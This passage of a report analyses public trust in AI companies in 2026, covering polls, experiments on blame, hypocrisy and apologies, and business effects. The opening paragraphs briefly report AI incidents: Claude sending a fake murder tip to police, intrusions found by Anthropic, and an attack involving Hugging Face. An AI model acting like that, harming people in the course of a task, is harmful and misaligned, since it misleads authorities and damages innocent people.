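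Disclosure is also better evidence of candour when the company had a choice. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long in July, because Hugging Face was already investigating. The police tip came out after the White House had begun to require disclosure, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's announcement of 30 July is better evidence, because the victims had noticed nothing and Anthropic could have stayed silent, as Google did.

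Counting disclosures would be a poor way to rank the companies. Anthropic found its three intrusions because it searched for them, and a company that never searches has nothing to report. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and had proposed that companies systematically log every case and open the most serious ones to independent investigation. Such a log would make it easier to tell when a company had not disclosed an incident. The investigators would also need to choose which weeks to examine. OpenAI did not let METR and Redwood do this.

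## How the public assigns blame and when trust recovers

Surveys give a rough idea of how much the public trusted the AI industry in 2026, and experiments in psychology and marketing help explain whom people blame when AI fails and what changes their minds. None of the experiments discussed here tested a frontier AI company, so applying their findings to OpenAI or Anthropic takes some guesswork.

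### How much people trust AI and its makers

Most Americans were already wary of AI before the failures of summer 2026. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly selected American adults and found more negative than positive views in every one. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, 9% said it made them more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer. When Pew first asked in 2021, about twice as many people were concerned as excited.

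People can distrust AI without distrusting the companies that make it, and many survey questions don't measure either precisely. Pew asks about confidence in "U.S. companies to develop and use" AI responsibly, and Gallup asks about trust in "businesses" that use it. Someone answering either question might be thinking of a bank or an employer. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported in *Americans and AI 2026* that about six in ten adults lacked confidence in companies. The full results from Pew Research Center (2026) are almost identical to those of August 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that trust fell from 31% to 27% over a year, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30.

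*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) used surveys by the polling company Morning Consult that asked about AI companies specifically. More people distrusted than trusted these companies to use AI responsibly, by 14 percentage points. The gap was wider for large technology companies (18 points) and the federal government (28 points). When asked which statements about AI companies they agreed with, only 12% of respondents chose the statement that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% chose the statement that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% chose neither.

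The leaders' warnings about AI don't seem to have given the industry a reputation for frankness. In the same survey, 13% agreed that AI companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products, while 33% agreed that they dismiss or play down legitimate concerns.

Many Americans have no opinion of AI company leaders. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* reports that 12% viewed Amodei favourably and 13% unfavourably. In Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, 18% viewed Altman favourably and 28% unfavourably, while 31% were unfamiliar with him.

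A CNBC poll of people aged 18 to 34 found much more hostility. TechSpot reported that, for each of nine technology leaders, at least 65% of respondents did not trust that leader to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, was the most trusted at 35%, followed by Altman at 31%. Common Dreams (2026) listed Amodei among the leaders whom more than two-thirds distrusted, so his warnings had not earned him much trust in this age group. But Nadella's figures of 35% trust and 65% distrust add up to 100%, which suggests that the poll had no option for people without an opinion. Some respondents may have chosen distrust because they had never heard of the person.

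| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Whom it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, for Pew | 17–23 February | 5,119 US adults | US companies that develop and use AI | 59% had little or no confidence |
| Verasight | 21–23 April | 2,000 US adults | Altman and Amodei | More unfavourable than favourable, by 10 points and 1 point |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 US adults | Businesses that use AI | 27% had some or a lot of trust |
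| Laughlin, for Morning Consult | 6 May | 1,048 US adults | AI companies | More distrust than trust, by 14 points |
| CNBC, reported by TechSpot | August | People aged 18–34 | Nine technology leaders | At least 65% distrusted each |

How a survey recruits its respondents also affects its accuracy. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for because they can be very inaccurate. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%. Pew and Gallup recruit at random, while Morning Consult uses online panels that people can sign up for, so its exact figures deserve less confidence.

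Wording makes a particularly large difference in surveys about human extinction. Quinnipiac University asked Americans in September 2026 how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. Morning Consult's survey that May gave people a list of 16 criticisms, and only 20% picked the one saying there was a real risk of AI companies' products ending human civilisation. The alarm in September may explain part of the gap, but it is also much easier to say that a frightening possibility concerns you than to pick it from a long list.

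### Anthropic's standing and the view from other countries

One ranking suggests that Anthropic has a much better reputation than its main competitor, OpenAI. Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in the 2026 Harris Poll of the 100 most visible companies in America. Republicans scored OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did, compared with a one-point gap in 2024. The two parties' scores for Anthropic were one point apart.

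Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms may not explain its good score in the ranking. Axios reports that the main survey ran from 13 February to 3 March, and Anthropic refused on 26 February, so many respondents had probably answered before they could have heard about it. Anthropic was new to the ranking (Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier score to compare. The score also depends on a company's business prospects and relevance as well as trust. Only people who said they were familiar with a company rated it, and Laughlin found that 73% of Americans had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, so its good score comes from a minority who follow the subject.

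Distrust is much weaker in many other countries. ChatGPT's net trust score from Morning Consult, the share of people who trust the brand minus the share who distrust it, was 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. The communications firm Edelman surveyed nearly 34,000 people in 28 countries for its 2026 Trust Barometer, according to Campaign Asia's *Foreign companies lose trust edge as APAC turns inward, Edelman finds*. Trust in technology companies fell three points worldwide. Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, reported that this trust was about 30 points lower in the United States than in China, and that the gap was even wider for AI companies. Jones cautioned that China controls information tightly, so people there may have heard less about the industry's failures.

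The largest study, by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, measured trust in AI itself. They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About two thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. The survey ended more than a year before the incidents of 2026, so it is a useful baseline but can't show how people reacted to them.

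### Whom people blame when an AI fails

People may blame a company less when an algorithm makes a mistake than when an employee does. Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi tested this in eight experiments about brands that had harmed customers (*When Algorithms Fail*, 2021). Participants judged the brand less harshly when the error came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. The researchers argue that people hold an algorithm less responsible because they don't think of it as having intentions or making choices, and that some of this leniency extends to the brand.

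The leniency shrank or disappeared when the algorithm seemed human, learned from data, performed a subjective task, or interacted with customers. All four conditions apply to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. It has a name and a conversational manner, and people ask it for advice on matters of judgement. The companies with the most advanced AI therefore probably benefit least from this leniency.

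A second series of experiments found that people generalize more from an AI's failure than from a person's. *Algorithmic Transference*, published by Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung in 2023, reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. Participants read about a mistake that an AI system or an official had made in a public service, such as allocating benefits. They thought another AI system was more likely to repeat the AI's mistake than another official was to repeat the official's. Participants saw AI systems as much alike but expected people to differ.

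The two findings are compatible because blaming someone is different from predicting what will happen next. If a bank's software wrongly rejects a loan application, the customer may think nobody meant any harm but still expect another bank's software to do the same. If a rude loan officer rejects it, the customer may be furious with that bank but expect better treatment at another.

A bank might limit the damage to its reputation by blaming its software. An AI company gains much less from this because the software is its product. Blaming the model may make the company seem less malicious, but the company is also telling customers that what they are paying for is unreliable.

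If people treat AI systems as similar, one company's failure also loses business for its competitors. Suppose a failure would cost the AI industry $10 billion in lost business, spread evenly over five companies. The company responsible would lose only $2 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend $3 billion on preventing the failure, even though the industry would be better off if it did. Careful companies therefore have a reason to support common safety rules, or at least to publicize how they differ from careless ones.

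People distinguish between AI brands to some extent. According to Laughlin, net trust (trust minus distrust) rose by six points for Google's Gemini and fell by 5.5 for xAI in the year to April 2026. Longoni and colleagues studied public services, where people rarely know who supplied the software. Users with a favourite chatbot may be less likely to assume that all chatbots share the same faults.

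### Promises and hypocrisy

A company that has promised to be careful also risks looking hypocritical when it fails. In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz showed people a firm's statement about its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it. People saw more hypocrisy when the statement came first. A statement made after the bad conduct also raised suspicion, but less so, perhaps because people can read it as a resolution to do better.

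Frontier AI companies mostly make their promises before the conduct those promises cover. Anthropic avoided openly contradicting its promise to pause by removing the promise before having to act on it.

Wagner and colleagues also found that when a company's statement came before its conduct, a vague statement made the company seem less hypocritical than a specific one. This is bad for outsiders, because a company can protect its reputation by promising something too vague to break. Warning people in advance that the company might fall short also helped, whether the statement or the conduct came first. Anthropic does something similar in its revised policy by admitting which protections it can't promise to adopt alone.

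*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), by Jillian Jordan and colleagues, helps explain the resentment. In five studies, they found that people who condemn bad behaviour seem more virtuous, and that condemning others is more convincing than claiming outright to be good. When someone who condemned a behaviour turns out to do it, people feel that the condemnation misled them. Participants judged such hypocrites more harshly than people who had simply lied about their own behaviour. They did not think badly of someone who condemned an action while admitting to doing it, but admitting to an unrelated fault did not help.

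If this theory is right, people won't resent Dario Amodei much for building a technology he calls dangerous, because he has always said he is building it. They will mind more if he compares competitors to tobacco companies and Anthropic then behaves as they do. The complaints about Anthropic's promise to pause fit this fairly well, since critics objected less to the new policy than to the assurances staff had given about the old one. But these critics follow AI policy closely, and half of Americans don't know who Amodei is, so most of the public may never have heard the complaints.

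### Apologies and denials

Whether an apology helps depends on what people think went wrong. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin, Cecily Cooper and Kurt Dirks showed participants a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous job. In one version the accountant hadn't known the rules well enough (a failure of competence), and in the other had broken them on purpose (a failure of integrity). An apology restored more trust than a denial after the failure of competence, but a denial worked better after the failure of integrity.

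Someone who apologizes admits guilt but also suggests that they will do better. People readily believe that someone can learn a subject such as tax law, so admitting a mistake in it does little lasting harm. But they tend to treat a single dishonest act as proof of a dishonest character, so admitting one does more harm than the promise to improve does good.

Kim and colleagues also found that denying an accusation of dishonesty backfired if evidence of guilt came out later. Frontier companies keep detailed logs, employ people who may leak, and face lawsuits that can force them to hand over emails. A false denial is therefore a bad strategy for them even if they care only about their reputation. But an honest company's denial will sound just like a false one until the evidence appears.

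The experiments also give a company a reason to present a failure of integrity as one of competence. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack to missed signals and unclear rules, the sort of mistake that people can forgive. If executives heard a warning and put the release schedule first, as the leaked account suggested, better rules would not address the main complaint. Kim's participants judged one accountant, whereas a company can dismiss the people responsible and claim that its character has changed.

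### When trust has recovered

Trust in the use of AI has risen before without any notable apology from the industry. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* reported that the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly grew from 21% in 2023 to 31% in May 2025. It fell to 27% the following year. Nobody has established why trust rose, though people may have grown used to the products.

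Opinion can also move quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October 2026, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Some of the change may be sampling error, and the poll was about AI rather than the companies that make it. Still, opinion of AI doesn't seem to have begun to fall sharply, even though the leading companies had spent much of September warning of catastrophe.

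Individual companies can recover from a public backlash. *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) noted that the year's biggest gains went to UnitedHealth, Tesla and Southwest Airlines, all of which had recently faced one. But a company with an unusually bad score has more room to rise than to fall, and its score is likely to improve somewhat once news coverage fades, whether or not the company has changed anything.

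An AI company can't count on regaining trust as news coverage fades, because its products keep changing. An airline that fixes its scheduling system can point to months of punctual flights. An AI company that makes one model safe soon replaces it with a more capable one, and the old model's good record is only weak evidence that the new one is safe.

### Lying about AI

A recent experiment tested how consumers react when a company misleads them about its use of AI. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictional company that said either that it used AI or that it didn't. Months later they fell ill, the insurer paid less than they had expected, and they learned whether it had used AI to calculate their cover. Each participant saw one of the four possible combinations and gave ratings from 1 to 7:

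| What the insurer said | What it did | Attitude to the insurer | Feeling of betrayal | Likelihood of renewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | 3.39 | 4.37 | 3.06 |
| Uses AI | Used AI | 2.49 | 5.06 | 2.04 |
| Uses AI | No AI | 2.44 | 5.20 | 2.22 |
| No AI | Used AI | 2.12 | 5.51 | 1.95 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla found that, of the two insurers that said they didn't use AI, the one caught using it did far worse. Attitudes toward it were 0.97 standard deviations lower, which is large for an experiment of this kind, and willingness to renew was 0.78 lower. Feelings of betrayal statistically accounted for part of the effect. They found no significant difference between the two insurers that said they did use AI. They concluded that hiding AI use damages a company but falsely boasting about it does not.

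The second conclusion is doubtful because each comparison changes two things. The insurer that hid its AI had both lied and used AI on a sick customer, and people may dislike both. The insurer that falsely claimed to use AI had lied but not used it, so the two effects could cancel out. Comparing insurers with the same actual AI use separates the effects. Among those that didn't use AI, the liar scored 0.95 points lower on attitude than the honest one, a gap unlikely to be due to sampling chance. Among those that did, the gap was only 0.37 points. This suggests that falsely claiming to use AI did more damage than hiding its use.

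A frontier company that exaggerates its safeguards is making a false boast, so the study's headline result should not reassure it. The insurer that openly used AI scored 2.49, far below the one that honestly used none, and people were about as unwilling to renew with it as with the one that had lied. Openness may prevent some anger about deception, but it doesn't make people like what the company discloses. These results come from one imaginary insurer that had just disappointed its customer, and the researchers say that others should repeat the test in different industries.

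### Should companies stop talking about safety?

Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argued that Amodei frightens the public by talking about safety so much. Airlines learned to avoid the subject in advertising, and by the 1930s they were leaving out mountains, night flights and maintenance work because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert told Gioino that the disaster finally persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe".

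Gioino thinks Anthropic is repeating the mistake. Its talk of catastrophic risk reassures engineers and business customers, who take it as a sign of diligence. But a general audience may conclude that all AI is dangerous, including Anthropic's. Her main example is an Anthropic commercial with tombstones, which Sam Altman said he had taken for satire.

In a post on X, Amodei wrote that people think badly of AI because the industry hasn't yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases, and not because its leaders discuss the risks.

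The timing gives him some support. Leaders of the main AI companies were already warning of extinction in 2023, and Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI rose over the next two years. Trust can therefore rise despite such warnings, although it might have risen faster without them. Gioino's side has some evidence too. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but the experiments didn't test trust in the companies.

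A speaker can persuade people that AI is dangerous without earning their trust to manage it. In spring 2026, the consultancy Slingshot Strategies asked Americans to respond in their own words to Elon Musk's statement that AI is a fundamental risk. Its *Focus Poll* (2026) reports that the warning resonated with many of them, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk. That response is sensible, because a warning that a technology could destroy civilisation is a reason to want controls on it without being a particular reason to put the speaker in charge of them.

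The airline comparison also leaves out why airlines can stay quiet about danger in their advertising. Regulators certify their aircraft, independent investigators publish reports on crashes, and flying has become very safe. Passengers who want to know about the danger can look up decades of accident figures. AI companies have no comparable record and face much weaker inspection. If they stopped talking about risks, outsiders would lose one of their main sources of information about those risks. The comparison is a good argument against showing tombstones in a commercial, but airlines also publish a great deal about safety outside their advertising.

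Most people say they want more openness. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reported a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 76% said companies weren't transparent enough about how they use AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that the same share wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers. But people can want information without rewarding the company that provides it, as the honest insurer found. These polls also asked about the use of AI in general, and someone who wants to know whether AI rejected their loan application may not want to read a 244-page report on a model's hacking skills.

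### Whether lost trust costs companies anything

For several years, Americans used AI more, but their opinion of it did not improve. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although Pew changed its question slightly in between. Laughlin reported similar growth, and use kept rising after trust in the main AI brands peaked in October 2025.

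The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and most of the same people again in June and July. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, while the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. These changes are larger than sampling error would easily explain.

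Distrust may not explain the drop in use. The survey did not ask about trust in AI companies, and the share of people expecting AI to harm the country fell from 42% to 39% over the same months, a change within the margin of error. Students and office workers may use chatbots less in summer. A third round of the survey in the winter would help show whether people had begun to give up AI.

Sales to businesses depend even less on public opinion. Only 6% of American adults told Pew in February that they ever used Claude, yet by September Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $100 billion. The people most likely to choose or pay for AI at work are also less hostile to the industry. In Morning Consult's survey, trust in AI companies exceeded distrust by 11 points among people earning at least $100,000, while distrust exceeded trust by 22 points among those earning under $50,000.

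Investors have not punished the industry much for its unpopularity either. Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading in November, after months of alarming news. Facebook's experience in 2018 was similar. Its shares fell about 18% in under two weeks after newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent, but the shares recovered within two months. Facebook's daily users worldwide kept growing in number. The largest direct cost to the company was a $5 billion government fine in 2019.

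Lost trust may likewise hurt AI companies mainly through politics. In the Annenberg survey, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, by far the largest change it measured. Frequent users of AI were as opposed as everyone else, at 60%. People who dislike the industry can keep using ChatGPT for work and still vote against a local data centre. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that people wanted lawmakers to rein in AI but trusted neither party to do it.

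Anthropic's lawyers seem to have reached a similar view of the danger. In August, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic's prospectus would describe public hostility to AI and data centres as a key risk, a subject SpaceX's prospectus had hardly mentioned earlier in the year. When a company is short of computing power, the cancellation of a data centre can hurt it more than the loss of many subscribers.
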